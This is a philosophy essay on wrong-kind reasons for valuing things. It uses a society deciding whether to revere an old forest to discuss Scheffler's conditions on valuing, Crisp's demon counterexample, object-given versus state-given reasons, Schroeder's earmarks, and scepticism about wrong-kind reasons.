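# Wrong-kind reasons for adopting values, and how to tell moral learning from motivated value change

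## Holding a value and changing one

In the philosophy of value, a right-kind reason for an attitude bears on whether the attitude is correct, as evidence does for a belief. A wrong-kind reason favours having the attitude without bearing on whether it is correct. If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that it rained in Lisbon yesterday, the money makes the belief profitable but is not evidence that it rained. The same problem arises for values, because people come to care about music, honesty or a country both for what these things are like and for the good effects of caring, such as being calmer or easier to live with. Philosophers ask whether someone who adopts a value for its good effects has learned anything, or whether some process has merely installed the value in her. They can also ask whether the difference between learning a value and having it installed separates moral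 growth from corruption when people, or whole societies, reflect on their values for a very long time.

Suppose a society owns an old forest and has to decide whether to value it for its own sake, and not only for the timber and clean water it supplies. It could survey the forest. Botanists would count the lichens, historians would date the oaks, other people would spend a lot of time there, and they would all argue about what they found. If the forest deserves to be valued this way, some of them may come to see that. But the society's council also knows of a report that societies which revere something in nature have fewer feuds. So it could leave the forest unstudied and start a school programme to teach reverence for it, with songs, ceremonies and a yearly visit. The survey and the school programme might both leave the citizens with the same feelings about the forest.

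### What valuing is

Samuel Scheffler, in his essay "Valuing" (2010), proposed four conditions that a person meets when she values something for more than its usefulness. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, lists them with opera as the example, and they carry over to the forest easily enough. A citizen who values the forest

1. believes that it is good, valuable or worthy;
2. is open to a range of emotions about it, such as grief when a storm flattens a stand of oaks;
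3. experiences those emotions as merited, so that the grief does not embarrass her;
4. treats some facts about the forest as reasons for action, for instance when she votes on a road that would run through it.

Scheffler's third condition covers only the emotions. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, extends it to belief and motivation, so that a person who values something takes these to be warranted too. This version fits the forest example better, because a woman who learns at forty what the school programme was for may be at ease with her grief over the oaks but start to wonder whether her belief is warranted.

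Callard adds that the parts of valuing have to inform one another. Someone who values a painting understands why it is good partly through the pleasure she takes in its composition. If she judged it good and took pleasure in it, but neither informed the other, she would not yet value it. This is a difficulty for the school programme, because lessons could supply the belief and ceremonies the emotion, and a pupil might leave with every item on Scheffler's list and still not value the forest in Callard's sense.

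Valuing something involves more than believing it is valuable. Some philosophers have denied this, including Michael Smith, who wrote in 1992 that the two are the same. David Lewis had already pointed out that any such analysis risks circularity unless it explains what believing a thing valuable consists in. Ordinary psychological evidence also counts against it. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but her friends would be mystified if she travelled to Germany to hear some, whereas the same trip makes sense for her mother, who values opera. Kubala's explanation is that emotion and motivation take up time and attention, so we can value only so many things, but there is no limit in principle to how many we can judge good. Similarly, a foreigner who is convinced by the survey believes that the forest is valuable, but she need not worry about the road.

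Desire falls short of valuing for a different reason. Callard observes that a person can be emotionally vulnerable to a thing, and disposed to protect it, while thinking badly of it and wishing she did not care. A logger might long for the forest whenever he is away, but consider the longing sentimental and want to be rid of it. He wants to be in the forest but does not value it, because he does not approve of his attachment. He can disown the longing as a stray feeling, which is much harder to do with a belief, an emotion and a habit of action that support each other.

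Kubala accepts that people can believe a thing is valuable without valuing it, and argues that the reverse happens too. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional football is worthless because the players earn too much for the good they do and the spectators waste their time. Then Rafael spends the 2008 European championship in Munich. He starts going to pubs for the matches, learns about the German players, is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and thinks his frustration is perfectly appropriate. He still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. Kubala holds that Rafael values football all the same, and that many people likewise value trashy television while thinking it worthless. If he is right, valuing does not require the belief in Scheffler's first condition. The cases are persuasive for amusements but less so for reverence, since it is hard to picture someone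 who reveres a forest and sincerely says there is nothing good about it. The forest example can therefore keep all four conditions.

Kubala offers two tests that are useful for the forest whatever one thinks of Rafael. The first identifies what a person really values. Rafael may have cared only about the excitement of the tournament, and we could find out by seeing whether he keeps following football after it ends. Similarly, the pupils may care about the singing and the day out rather than the trees, and we could find out by stopping the ceremonies and seeing who still visits. The second test is for whether I value something only as a means. If I do, I would give it up without a sense of loss once I could get the same goods elsewhere.

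Suppose court reform brings the society all the peace the council hoped to get from reverence. The council could close the school programme without regret, but a woman who went through it twenty years earlier would mind very much if somebody then cut down the oaks. The council valued the forest only as a means, if at all, while she values it for its own sake. So the programme can produce real valuing. To judge whether anything went wrong, we have to examine how her values changed, because the values she ended up with won't settle the question.

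### Three questions about a change

Callard distinguishes a change in someone's values from progress in them, since some changes are for the worse, and her essay covers only changes for the better. That is reasonable in an essay about education. In the forest case, part of the dispute is whether the change is for the better, and "better" can mean several things, so three questions need separate answers.

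- *Is the new value correct?* This concerns the forest. Valuing it for its own sake is correct if the forest merits that response, as danger merits fear; philosophers also say that such an attitude is fitting. How anyone came by the attitude is irrelevant.
- *Did the change come about by good reasoning?* This concerns the route: whether considerations that bear on the forest's worth moved people, and whether people weighed them properly.
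- *Was it good that the change happened?* This takes in the consequences, and any wrong that somebody did in bringing the change about.

Now suppose that the forest does merit reverence, that the council chooses the school programme without asking whether it does, and that feuds fall by half. The pupils' new value is correct, and it was good, at least on balance, that they acquired it. The council may have reasoned very well, but it concluded only that reverence would be useful. Nobody reasoned their way to the conclusion that the forest merits reverence, so the pupils' value is correct only by luck.

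Good reasoning can also lead people to adopt an incorrect value, with disastrous results. Suppose the society chooses the survey instead, and the historians date the oaks to the twelfth century from a monastery's charter that no one has reason to doubt. The charter actually describes another wood. The oaks are a plantation from 1880 that supports very little life, and nothing else about them merits reverence. The citizens reason carefully from the evidence, come to value the forest for its own sake, and refuse to cut a firebreak through it. Ten years later a fire spreads through the unbroken forest and destroys a village.

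People often confuse these questions. Peace in the streets feels to them like confirmation that the forest was worth revering. A correct value can have any history, so learning that a value came from a school programme doesn't refute it, even if it seems to. A bad history does remove one reason for confidence in the value. If good reasoning produced a value, the fact that people hold it is some evidence that it is correct, but the pupils' reverence alone is no evidence that the forest is worth revering.

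### Reasons, motives and causes

To judge whether good reasoning produced a change, we need some way of telling what produced it. Callard distinguishes changes that people make in themselves from changes that they merely undergo. Someone who gives up meat because he thinks eating it is unethical has changed himself, unlike someone who stops because the shops run out. Her criterion, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is that people are active when they respond to what they take to be reasons. A change is a person's own work if she changes because she sees a reason to be in the changed condition, but if she cannot make sense of the change in that way, it happened to her.

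This distinction is too coarse for changes of value, because benefits can influence a change in more than one way. One example involves some adults in the forest society who were never pupils in the programme.

A widow has quarrelled with half her village. She notices that people who join the forest ceremonies tend to make peace with their neighbours, so she decides to attend, learn the songs, and try to come to revere the forest. She weighs this benefit openly. She can state it if asked, compare it with the costs, and change her mind if it turns out that the ceremonies reconcile nobody.

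A clerk read the survey when it came out and thought it weak. Since then most of his friends have come to revere the forest, and he has been rather lonely. He reads the survey again and finds it convincing; the objections that used to impress him now look pedantic. If someone asks why he changed his mind, he talks about lichens, and he means it. But he changed his mind because his wish for company biased how he weighed the evidence. This is an unnoticed motive. As with the widow's reason, the benefit of holding the value explains why he holds it. But he never considered that benefit as a reason, and he might well be dismayed to discover its influence.

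A third villager recovers from a long fever and finds that the forest moves her as it never did before. Neither anything she wanted nor anything she took to be a reason explains the change. It was merely caused, as when a person in one of Callard's examples loses an accent over years of living abroad.

The term "motivated value change" covers the widow and the clerk, because in both cases the benefits of holding the value drive the change, whether or not the person notices. It does not cover the convalescent. On Raz's criterion the widow is plainly active and the convalescent passive, but the clerk is hard to classify. Callard admits that some cases are hard, such as that of a person who takes up exercise under peer pressure, and she attributes the difficulty to our not being able to tell at once whether the change responds to reasons. The clerk presents a more basic problem. He responds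 to what he takes to be reasons, and so seems to meet the criterion, but the reasons he gives are not what moved him.

The widow's case shows another limit of the criterion. Her change is entirely her own work, but her reason for it has nothing to do with what the forest is like. It is a reason to be in a certain state of mind, usually called a state-given reason, as opposed to an object-given one. A person can therefore be fully the author of a change in her values without learning anything about the thing she now values.

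The schools show that a change in values can be made for one party's reasons and merely caused in another. The council openly weighed the benefit of peace, while the seven-year-olds sang the songs and grew up reverent without weighing anything. Asking whether a value came about "for a reason" is therefore incomplete until one adds whose reason it was. Foreseen side effects are a related case. Callard mentions a person who takes a job knowing that it will make her cynical, and who accepts this for the good she can do. She does not aim at the change, but Callard counts it as a response to reasons in an extended sense, because the person's existing values explain why she was willing to undergo it.

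### The long reflection

The same questions arise on a much larger scale in the long reflection, a period proposed by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill in which humanity, once safe from extinction and comparable catastrophes, would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. In *The Precipice* (2020), as excerpted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says the aim is a final answer to the question of what future would be best. If moral questions have true answers, this could be the true one. Otherwise, it could be the answer people would converge on under ideal reflection or, if they would not converge, "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives". He guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on this. According to *Book review* (2022), MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) contains a similar plan to delay irreversible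 changes until moral thinking is mature enough for people to be confident of their direction. Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill describes the danger as "the permanent entrenchment of flawed human values".

The proposal has critics, but anyone who accepts it has to care how values change along the way. Values would change many times over several centuries, and the people who gave the final answer would judge by the values they ended up with. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the best arguments are only one of many forces on what people believe, and "a weak force, unfortunately". He hopes that a long reflection would let reason, empathy and debate guide the outcome. If other forces mostly guided it, people might gradually adopt whichever values were most comfortable to hold and mistake the result for a discovery.

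Graduates of the school programme might not be able to tell from the inside whether they had learned something or had only been taught to feel reverence. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an extract from his book, writes of the harms that industry does to animals and the environment that "we increasingly see such harms for what they are". People describe a change of values this way when they think they have learned something, and here they may well have. But the graduates would talk about the forest in the same way. If the society sent out a survey five generations later to check whether the reverence was correct, every surveyor would have been raised by the programme, so the survey might not be an independent check.

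## The demon's reward and two kinds of reason

Many philosophers think that to call something worth valuing is to say that there is good reason to value it. This view is attractive, but it seems to allow a bad argument. The council could argue that revering the forest would bring peace, that peace is a good reason to revere it, and that the forest is therefore worth revering. No one would have to examine the forest to reach this conclusion.

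### Value as what there is reason to favour

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, trace the fitting-attitude analysis of value back to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that a thing is good when it is correct to love it. In 1947 A. C. Ewing defined "good" as "fitting object of a pro attitude", where a pro-attitude is any favourable attitude, such as desire, liking, approval or admiration. A thing has final value if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is fitting to favour it for its effects. The fitting attitude varies with the object. A brave person merits admiration, while a piece of old Chinese porcelain may merit both admiration and protective care.

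T. M. Scanlon revived the analysis in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), speaking of reasons where Ewing had spoken of fittingness. He called his version the buck-passing account because it holds that a thing's other properties, rather than its goodness, give us reasons. Parfit, who was inclined to accept the account, gives the example of a drug in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001). The drug is good because it is safe and effective, and these properties give us reason to prefer it, but its goodness adds no further reason. In the same way, the forest would be worth cherishing because features such as the age of its oaks and the variety of its lichens give people reason to cherish it, and its worth would not be an additional feature alongside these.

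The fitting-attitude analysis is attractive mainly because it explains why value matters to us. If goodness were a separate property, someone could ask why she should care about things that have it. On this analysis the question does not arise, because to call a thing good is to say that there is reason to care about it. The analysis also leaves open whether judgements about value state facts or express approval, so people on both sides of that dispute can accept it.

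W. D. Ross objected in 1939 that the analysis is circular. To admire someone, he thought, is partly to think her good, so we cannot explain goodness as what merits admiration. Ewing replied that we can admire a person for her courage without first thinking her good. That may be right about admiration, but it does not help with valuing in Scheffler's sense, which includes the belief that the thing is good. A defender of the analysis should therefore explain the forest's worth by a simpler attitude, such as awe or cherishing, which need not include that belief.

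### The saucer of mud

The best-known counterexample comes from a 2000 book review by the philosopher Roger Crisp. An evil demon will inflict severe pain on me unless I prefer a certain saucer of mud. Crisp says the threat makes the saucer "well worth preferring", but nobody would call it valuable in itself.

To see how the example damages the analysis, we need an exact statement of it. Lang (2008), in *The Right Kind of Solution to the Wrong Kind of Reason Problem*, puts the simplest buck-passing account roughly as follows: a thing is good if and only if some property of it, apart from its goodness, gives us a reason to favour it in some particular way. Suppose that the demon wants me to value the saucer for its own sake. Then the argument runs:

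1. If I value the saucer for its own sake, I will escape severe pain.
2. So I have a strong reason to value it for its own sake.
3. The saucer has a property that gives me this reason, namely that valuing it will shield me from punishment.
4. So, according to the account, the saucer is good for its own sake.

The argument doesn't depend on what mud is like. If the demon had picked a doorknob, or something thoroughly bad, the same steps would have led to the conclusion that it was good.

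One reply is that the saucer has only indirect value, since I could not value it if it did not exist. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that people can hope for and desire things that do not exist, so the attitude may not need the saucer. They add that without the saucer I would not be in this unpleasant situation. In any case, indirect value is irrelevant, because the argument's conclusion is that the mud is valuable for its own sake.

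Another reply is that the property in step 3 is a fact about my attitude, not a real property of the saucer of mud. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen therefore change the case so that the demon demands admiration for itself. The reason now comes from the demon's readiness to punish anyone who does not admire it, which is as real a feature of the demon as any other part of its character. I have a strong reason to admire the demon, but that does not make it admirable.

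The same problem arises without coercion. If the demon pays a fortune to everyone who admires it and punishes nobody, we still have a reason to admire it, and it is still not admirable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think some counterexamples would remain even if we ignored every reward and penalty and asked what we would have reason to admire if admiring had no further effects. Some philosophers hold that only mental states have final value. On their view, a landscape has no final value, but cherishing it might be good in itself, so there would be a reason to cherish it even if doing so had no further effects.

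The problem also arises without a demon. Hedonists think that only pleasure is valuable for its own sake, but it has been a common view since Joseph Butler's sermons of the 1720s that people who pursue only pleasure get less of it. A hedonist may therefore conclude that we have reason to value knowledge, freedom and our friends for their own sakes, because we will be happier if we do. If value is simply what there is reason to favour, then these things are valuable for their own sakes and hedonism is false. Hedonism may well be false, but a definition of value should not be enough to refute it.

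There can also be wrong-kind reasons not to have an attitude that its object merits. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who raised the general issue in 2000, describe a rich and generous friend who will give you less if he suspects you of envying him. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable. Some wrong-kind reasons do not concern benefits. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that parents may have a moral duty to cherish their children, however unworthy the children are.

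Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. Anyone who explains value by reasons for attitudes needs a general, non-circular way to separate the reasons that bear on a thing's value from those that do not. They cannot define the right kind as reasons that show the thing to be valuable, because value is what the analysis is meant to explain. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not think that the other reasons are bad ones. If a demon really threatened me, I would be foolish to ignore it, and the threat would be the wrong kind of reason only for the purpose of explaining value.

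### Facts about the object and facts about the attitude

The obvious line to draw is between facts about a thing and facts about our attitude to it. Parfit draws it for desires. A reason to want something is *object-given* when it comes from a fact about the thing, and *state-given* when it comes from a fact about having the desire. Either kind can be intrinsic, concerning what the thing or the desire is like in itself, or instrumental, concerning the good that the thing or having the desire would do.

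Usefulness can provide either kind of reason. If the council wants to keep the forest because it supplies clean water, the reason is object-given, because the forest supplies the water whether or not anyone cares about it. The reason is not object-given if the council wants people to revere the forest because reverence prevents feuds, since that benefit comes from the reverence itself.

Piller (2006), in *Kinds of Practical Reasons*, calls the two sorts *content-related* and *attitude-related*, and offers a test. A reason for an attitude is content-related if one can specify the feature that gives the reason without mentioning that attitude. If I want to eat an apple because apples are healthy, I can state my reason without mentioning my wanting one. But if my reason is that I would like to be a person who wants apples, I have to mention the wanting. In the forest cases, "the oaks are eight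 hundred years old" is a content-related reason for reverence because it does not mention reverence, whereas "people who revere the forest have fewer feuds" is attitude-related.

Piller borrows a story from Amartya Sen to show that attitude-related reasons explain some ordinary behaviour. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The polite boy invites the other to choose, and is upset when he takes the large one. When asked, the polite boy admits that he would have taken the small one himself, so it is puzzling that he complains about getting it. Piller explains that the large apple is better, but preferring it when the choice is yours is impolite. The polite boy's reason to prefer the small apple when he is choosing comes from the politeness of that preference, not from the apple itself. It gives him no reason to be pleased when someone leaves the small apple for him.

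The same division appears in very different attitudes. For belief, the standard comparison is between two arguments for believing in God. Anselm argued in the eleventh century that God is the greatest being anyone can conceive, and that a being who existed only in the mind would not be the greatest. If the argument works, it shows that God exists. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that believing in God has an infinite expected benefit. If there is any chance that God exists and rewards believers forever, that chance multiplied by an infinite reward is still infinite, and it outweighs any finite loss from believing. But Pascal's wager does not make God's existence any more likely, so someone who thought the odds were a thousand to one against it before hearing the wager should still think so afterwards. Anselm's reason is object-given, because it concerns the proposition believed, and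 Pascal's is state-given.

The usual example for intention is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a large reward for forming the intention to drink a toxin that will make you ill, and you get the money whether or not you go on to drink it. The object of the intention is drinking the toxin, so the object-given reasons are reasons for or against drinking it, and these are all against. The reward is a reason to have the intention, but not a reason to drink. Hieronymi notes in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) that nuclear deterrence has the same structure, since a government may think it useful to intend to retaliate without thinking that it should ever do so.

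In Hieronymi's example about desire, a player's team must win tonight to reach the championships, which gives her an object-given reason to want to win. Her teammates would also be disappointed or offended if she did not want to win, which gives her a state-given reason. This second reason concerns her desire and not the result, because her teammates might be just as offended if they found out about her indifference after an easy victory.

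The demon wants people to value something worthless, so it is easy to see that something is wrong. The player's case is harder because both of her reasons favour the same desire, and winning is worth wanting anyway. Even if she wanted to win only because of her teammates' feelings, she could still have exactly the desire that the game calls for. If the forest merits reverence, the school programme is more like the player's case than the demon's. The council's reason then supports a fitting attitude without showing that it is fitting.

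The definitions are less exact than they look. The saucer argument restated a fact about my attitude as a property of the mud, and philosophers disagree about whether any way of distinguishing object from attitude can prevent this.

### Schroeder's four marks

Most people can tell that Pascal and Anselm offered different sorts of reason, whatever the right definition of the difference is. Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, lists four features, which he calls earmarks, that let us recognize the difference before we have a theory of it.

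- *Motivation.* If you find Anselm's argument convincing, you can believe in God because of it. It is much harder to believe in God directly because of Pascal's, and someone whom Pascal persuades usually has to take an indirect route. Schroeder does not need the stronger claim that direct belief is impossible.
- *Rationality.* Awareness of good evidence makes a belief more rational as a belief, but awareness of the rewards of believing does not. Schroeder leaves open whether there is some broader sense in which Pascal showed that it is rational to believe.
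- *Correctness.* A belief is correct if and only if it is true. Evidence bears on whether it is true and rewards do not.
- *Flavour.* Reasons like Pascal's have a recognisable feel, which we notice again when we meet similar reasons for other attitudes.

The reward in the toxin puzzle has most of the same marks as the demon's. It is hard to intend to drink the toxin just to get the reward, and the reward does not seem to make the intention rational. The case also resembles Pascal's wager. It is less clear whether the reward bears on the intention's correctness, because philosophers agree that a true belief is correct but disagree about what makes an intention correct.

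A reason can also have some of these marks without the others. There are correct and incorrect ways to tie a knot, and an offer of ten dollars to handle the rope in some other way does not make that way correct. Schroeder thinks the offer also has the familiar flavour of a wrong-kind reason. But you would have no trouble doing it for the money, and doing so need not be irrational if ten dollars is worth more to you than a secure knot. The offer therefore resembles Pascal's wager in correctness and flavour, but not in motivation or rationality.

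Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *What's Wrong With the Wrong Kind of Reasons?*, warn that none of the marks is beyond dispute. They also point out that "wrong kind" means different things for different attitudes. For admiration or desire, the demon's reason is of the wrong kind because it undermines the analysis of value in terms of reasons. But nobody here is trying to explain value by reasons for belief, so Pascal's reason must be of the wrong kind in some other sense. It might be the wrong kind of reason to base a belief on, to make a belief rational, or to make a belief correct, and a reason could be wrong in one of these ways but not the others.

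### Four marks in the forest

All four marks appear to some extent in the reasons for valuing the forest, but less clearly than in reasons for belief.

Suppose that the widow who has quarrelled with her neighbours reads two pamphlets. One describes lichens that grow on these oaks and almost nowhere else, and the other reports that people who revere nature have fewer feuds. The pamphlet about lichens may move her as she reads. The one about feuds may convince her that she would be better off revering the forest, but she can't start revering it on the spot for that reason, so she goes to the ceremonies instead. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain the difficulty using the mud. To desire mud for its own sake, we might try to appreciate its colour, its texture or even its taste. But if we desired it because of what the desire would bring us, we would not desire it for its own sake. Likewise,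 if the widow revered the forest only to have fewer feuds, she would not value it for its own sake.

This resembles Pascal's case, except that reasons of the right kind can also leave people unmoved. Someone who finds the evidence for a claim convincing normally believes it straight away. But Callard thinks that opera is valuable and still does not value it, and a villager may accept everything in the survey and feel nothing in the forest. So a reason's failure to make someone value a thing is only weak evidence that the reason is of the wrong kind. Rewards can easily produce the actions that go with valuing, though, since they are ordinary reasons for action. The widow can visit the forest, learn the songs and vote against the road to make peace with her neighbours. She would then act like people who value the forest, but not yet for their reasons.

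Reasons about attitudes may also move us more directly when the attitude is not a belief. Piller observes that I may want my friends to be well partly because I want to be someone who cares about his friends. He admits that this reason is self-centred but thinks my concern for them can still be non-instrumental. In *Content-Related and Attitude-Related Reasons for Preferences* (2006), he notes that the established view recognises no attitude-related reasons for belief, and he argues against extending that view to preferences. If he is right, a citizen's wish to be someone who cares about old and living things might support her care for the forest without making that care instrumental. This is harder to believe of the wish for fewer feuds, which has nothing to do with what caring for a forest is like.

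Rationality raises a different difficulty. If I have considered overwhelming evidence for a belief and still don't believe it, I am irrational. But nobody has to value everything worth valuing, because time and attention are limited, as Kubala's explanation of the gap between valuing and judging valuable implies. Suppose a country has ten forests, all equally worthy of reverence, and a man has time to care properly about only one. It seems sensible for him to choose the one near his daughter's house because caring about it would bring them together. That benefit does not show that this forest is worthier than the others, but it does help to settle which of them he should come to love. Beliefs leave no similar room for choice, because if ten propositions are equally well supported, I can believe all ten.

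The council's reason looks like Pascal's in that neither bears on correctness. The number of feuds makes no difference to the oaks, just as the rewards of belief make no difference to whether God exists. However, we can explain what it is for a belief to be true without mentioning reasons to believe it, and then say that the right kind of reasons are those that bear on its truth. We can't do the same for values if we accept the fitting-attitude analysis. On that analysis, the forest's worth consists in there being reasons of the right kind to value it, so we can't use its worth to identify those reasons. A philosopher who thinks that worth is a separate property avoids this circle, but then has to explain why that property gives anyone a reason to care.

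The forest's history may also change what it merits. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, as a dress may be because Princess Diana wore it. Suppose the council teaches reverence for the forest solely to prevent feuds, and for two hundred years enemies meet under the oaks to make peace. The forest is then the place where the country's feuds ended, and this fact about it is plausibly a reason to cherish it for its own sake. The council's original reason was still of the wrong kind, but acting on it may have given the council's descendants a reason of the right kind. Pascal's readers, by contrast, could not bring God into existence by believing in him.

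Most people will notice that the council's reasoning has something in common with the wager. The mark is less helpful for benefits that only people who already care about a thing receive. Parfit, following Butler, says that to enjoy many games we must want to win for some reason other than the enjoyment. Similarly, walking in the forest may give deep joy only to people who love the forest. On Piller's test, the joy is then an attitude-related reason for loving the forest, because we can't describe it without mentioning the love. But a villager telling a stranger what was good about the forest would probably mention the joy early on, and the stranger would not think she had changed the subject.

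## Disputes over the two kinds of reason

Only people who love the forest get deep joy from walking in it, but that joy seems to count in the forest's favour. Cases like this make it hard to say exactly how the two kinds of reason differ. Philosophers disagree about whether the benefits of an attitude are reasons for it at all. They also disagree about whether the distinction between object-given and state-given reasons is the right one and, if not, what should replace it.

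### Reasons for an attitude, or only for wanting it

Parfit thought that a state-given reason to have a desire is better described as an object-given reason to want to have that desire, and to try to have it. Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) similarly distinguishes between its being rational to feel something and its being rational to want to feel it. If they are right, the fact that reverent people have fewer feuds gives the widow a reason to want to revere the forest, and to go to the ceremonies in the hope that she will, but no reason to revere it. Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, call this view scepticism about wrong-kind reasons. They point out that it would remove the problem for the analysis of value. If the demon's threat is no reason to admire the demon, it is not a counterexample to the claim that admirable things are those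 we have sufficient reason to admire.

The sceptics' main argument rests on a principle, which Joseph Raz defends, that a fact is a reason to do something only if people can do it for that reason. Nobody can admire a demon for the reason that it tortures those who don't. The threat of torture can be a reason only for wanting to admire the demon, or for taking some step to bring that admiration about, such as visiting a hypnotist.

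Persson's *Primary and Secondary Reasons* explains the difference in terms of reasoning. Suppose Pascal's reader wants eternal bliss and thinks she will get it if and only if she believes in God. She can reason from there to a desire to believe in God, but no reasoning she would accept leads from there to the belief itself. The reward is therefore a *primary* reason for wanting to believe, because she can respond to it directly with that desire and see the desire as justified. It is only a *secondary* reason for believing, because she would first have to look for evidence or avoid contrary evidence. Responding directly to something is not enough to make it a primary reason for the response. If you tell me you have just had an ice cream, I may want one at once, but my reason is how nice ice cream is, and your having had one only reminded me of that.

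Persson adds that if a reason to want an attitude were always a reason to have it, attitudes would be much easier to acquire than they are. The demon's threat is strong enough to make me want to desire a saucer of mud. On that view it should also be strong enough to make me desire the mud, but it isn't. Persson also imagines a demon that demands I have the desire on Friday of next week. I have a reason now to want to have the desire then, but it is unclear what it could mean to have a reason now for the desire itself, especially if the demon will wipe my memory in the meantime.

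Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree that the threat is a reason to want to admire the demon, but hold that it is also a reason to admire it. They argue that we have reasons to perform actions when their effects are good, so we should also have reasons for attitudes when the effects of having them are good. Persson replies that we can act at will. Once I want to open a window, I need no further reason to open it, so a reason to want to open it is also a reason to open it. But once I want to desire mud, I still need to find something desirable about mud before I can desire it.

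This reply explains the difference only if reasons must be able to move us in the right way, which is open to doubt. Gertken and Kiesewetter mention Schroeder's example of friends waiting at your house with a surprise party. The party is plausibly a reason for you to go home, but you could never go home for that reason, because knowing about the party would spoil the surprise. If Schroeder is right, a fact can be a reason to do something even though nobody can do it for that reason, and the sceptics need another argument.

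Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also describe a courtier who has good reason to be angry with the queen but is afraid of enraging her. If the danger is a reason against being angry, it can outweigh his reasons for anger. If it is only a reason for wanting not to be angry, he seems bound to stay angry and wish in vain that he were not. Persson thinks the sceptic describes the courtier better, because a strong wish not to be angry will lead him to stop thinking about what the queen did, and his anger will then probably fade. People do seem to get rid of inconvenient anger this way, and it is quite different from being persuaded that there was nothing to be angry about.

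Andrew Reisner, who defends pragmatic reasons for belief, gives a case with much higher stakes, in which a demon will destroy the world unless you believe something. Suppose all the evidence is against it. It sounds absurd to say that nothing counts in favour of your believing it. The sceptic can answer that you have an overwhelming reason to want the belief and to do whatever might produce it, and that not trying would be a terrible mistake. This explains most of the apparent absurdity, but not the thought that, if you somehow ended up with the belief, you would be believing as you should. The sceptic has to reject that thought or explain it away. A defender of wrong-kind reasons can accept it, but then has to say how to weigh the fate of the world against the evidence in determining what you should believe.

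Jonathan Way gave the sceptics a further argument, based on how reasons carry over from one thing to another. Roughly, if a pill would make me admire the demon, the demon's threat is a reason to take it. A doctor's generosity is a reason to admire her, but not a reason to take a pill that would make me admire her. The sceptic can easily explain this difference, since she thinks the threat is only a reason to bring the admiration about. Christopher Howard replied in a 2016 defence of wrong-kind reasons that Way's argument fails to support scepticism. A defender can say much of what the sceptic says here, because she agrees that the threat is a reason to bring the admiration about, though she thinks it is also a reason to admire the demon.

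The sceptics still have to explain what makes a fact a reason for wanting an attitude rather than a reason for the attitude itself, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that they must do this without relying on the notion of value. Gertken and Kiesewetter reply that everyone who explains value by reasons has to explain what makes a fact a reason for one response rather than another. But they agree that sceptics also have to explain why people so easily mistake a reason for wanting an attitude for a reason to have it.

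Both sides agree that a fall in the number of feuds doesn't show that the forest merits reverence, so the widow learns nothing about the forest from this benefit. They disagree about whether the benefit is a reason for her to revere it. Suppose that the ceremonies work and a visitor asks why she reveres the forest. If she cites the benefit to her neighbours, the defender will think that she has given a reason for her reverence. The sceptic will think that she has only explained why she wanted to become reverent, which is not what the visitor asked.

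### Leaving a question open

Many who accept that there are two kinds of reason take the right kind to be object-given and the wrong kind to be state-given. In *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, Schroeder argues that this view fails even for intention and belief, the two attitudes it was meant to fit best.

1. According to the object/state view, a right-kind reason that bears on intending to do something must be a reason for or against doing it.
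2. You are wondering whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. The coast road is beautiful and the traffic is terrible, so the trip is worthwhile only if your brother is in town. You think that he probably won't be, but he is going to ring this afternoon to tell you, and nothing depends on your deciding before then.
3. It is rational to wait, which means intending neither to go nor to stay at home. Your reason for waiting is that he is going to ring.
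4. This reason has the marks of the right kind. You can easily put off the decision because of it, being aware of it makes putting off the decision rational, and it doesn't feel like a bribe. The mark of correctness is little help with intentions.
5. But the fact that he is going to ring is neither a reason to go nor a reason to stay. It shows that there is a benefit in not having made up your mind, so it is a state-given reason.
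6. Therefore some state-given reasons are of the right kind.

Schroeder imagines being bribed with a thousand dollars not to decide, until half an hour before he gives a talk at Oxford, whether to wear clothes for it. He would find it very hard to stay undecided for the money, and the only rational intention would still be to wear clothes. So reasons for having no intention also come in a right and a wrong kind. The same is true of reasons for having no belief. When a doctor sends a suspicious spot on your skin for testing, it is probably harmless if all your earlier spots were. The pending results are not evidence either way, but they are a good reason not to conclude yet that the spot is harmless.

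Schroeder thinks the mistake came from a narrow choice of examples. Pascal's wager and the toxin puzzle both concern reasons to have an attitude. You can only drive to Los Angeles or not, so every reason that bears on the drive favours one or the other. But you can intend to go, intend not to go, or be undecided, and the object/state view cannot account for right-kind reasons to be undecided.

One reply is that withholding a decision is an attitude with its own object, so the reasons for it could be object-given. Schroeder answers that the coming call matters even for someone who has not thought about the trip and so is not withholding a decision. On his view, it might be perfectly rational for her to form an intention now if no call were coming, but it is not rational when one is. Another reply is that people need no reason to be undecided, since everyone starts out that way, and that the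 call only raises the standard that reasons for a decision have to meet. But an offer of money does not raise that standard, so anyone who gives this reply has to separate the right kind of standard-raiser from the wrong kind, which is the original problem.

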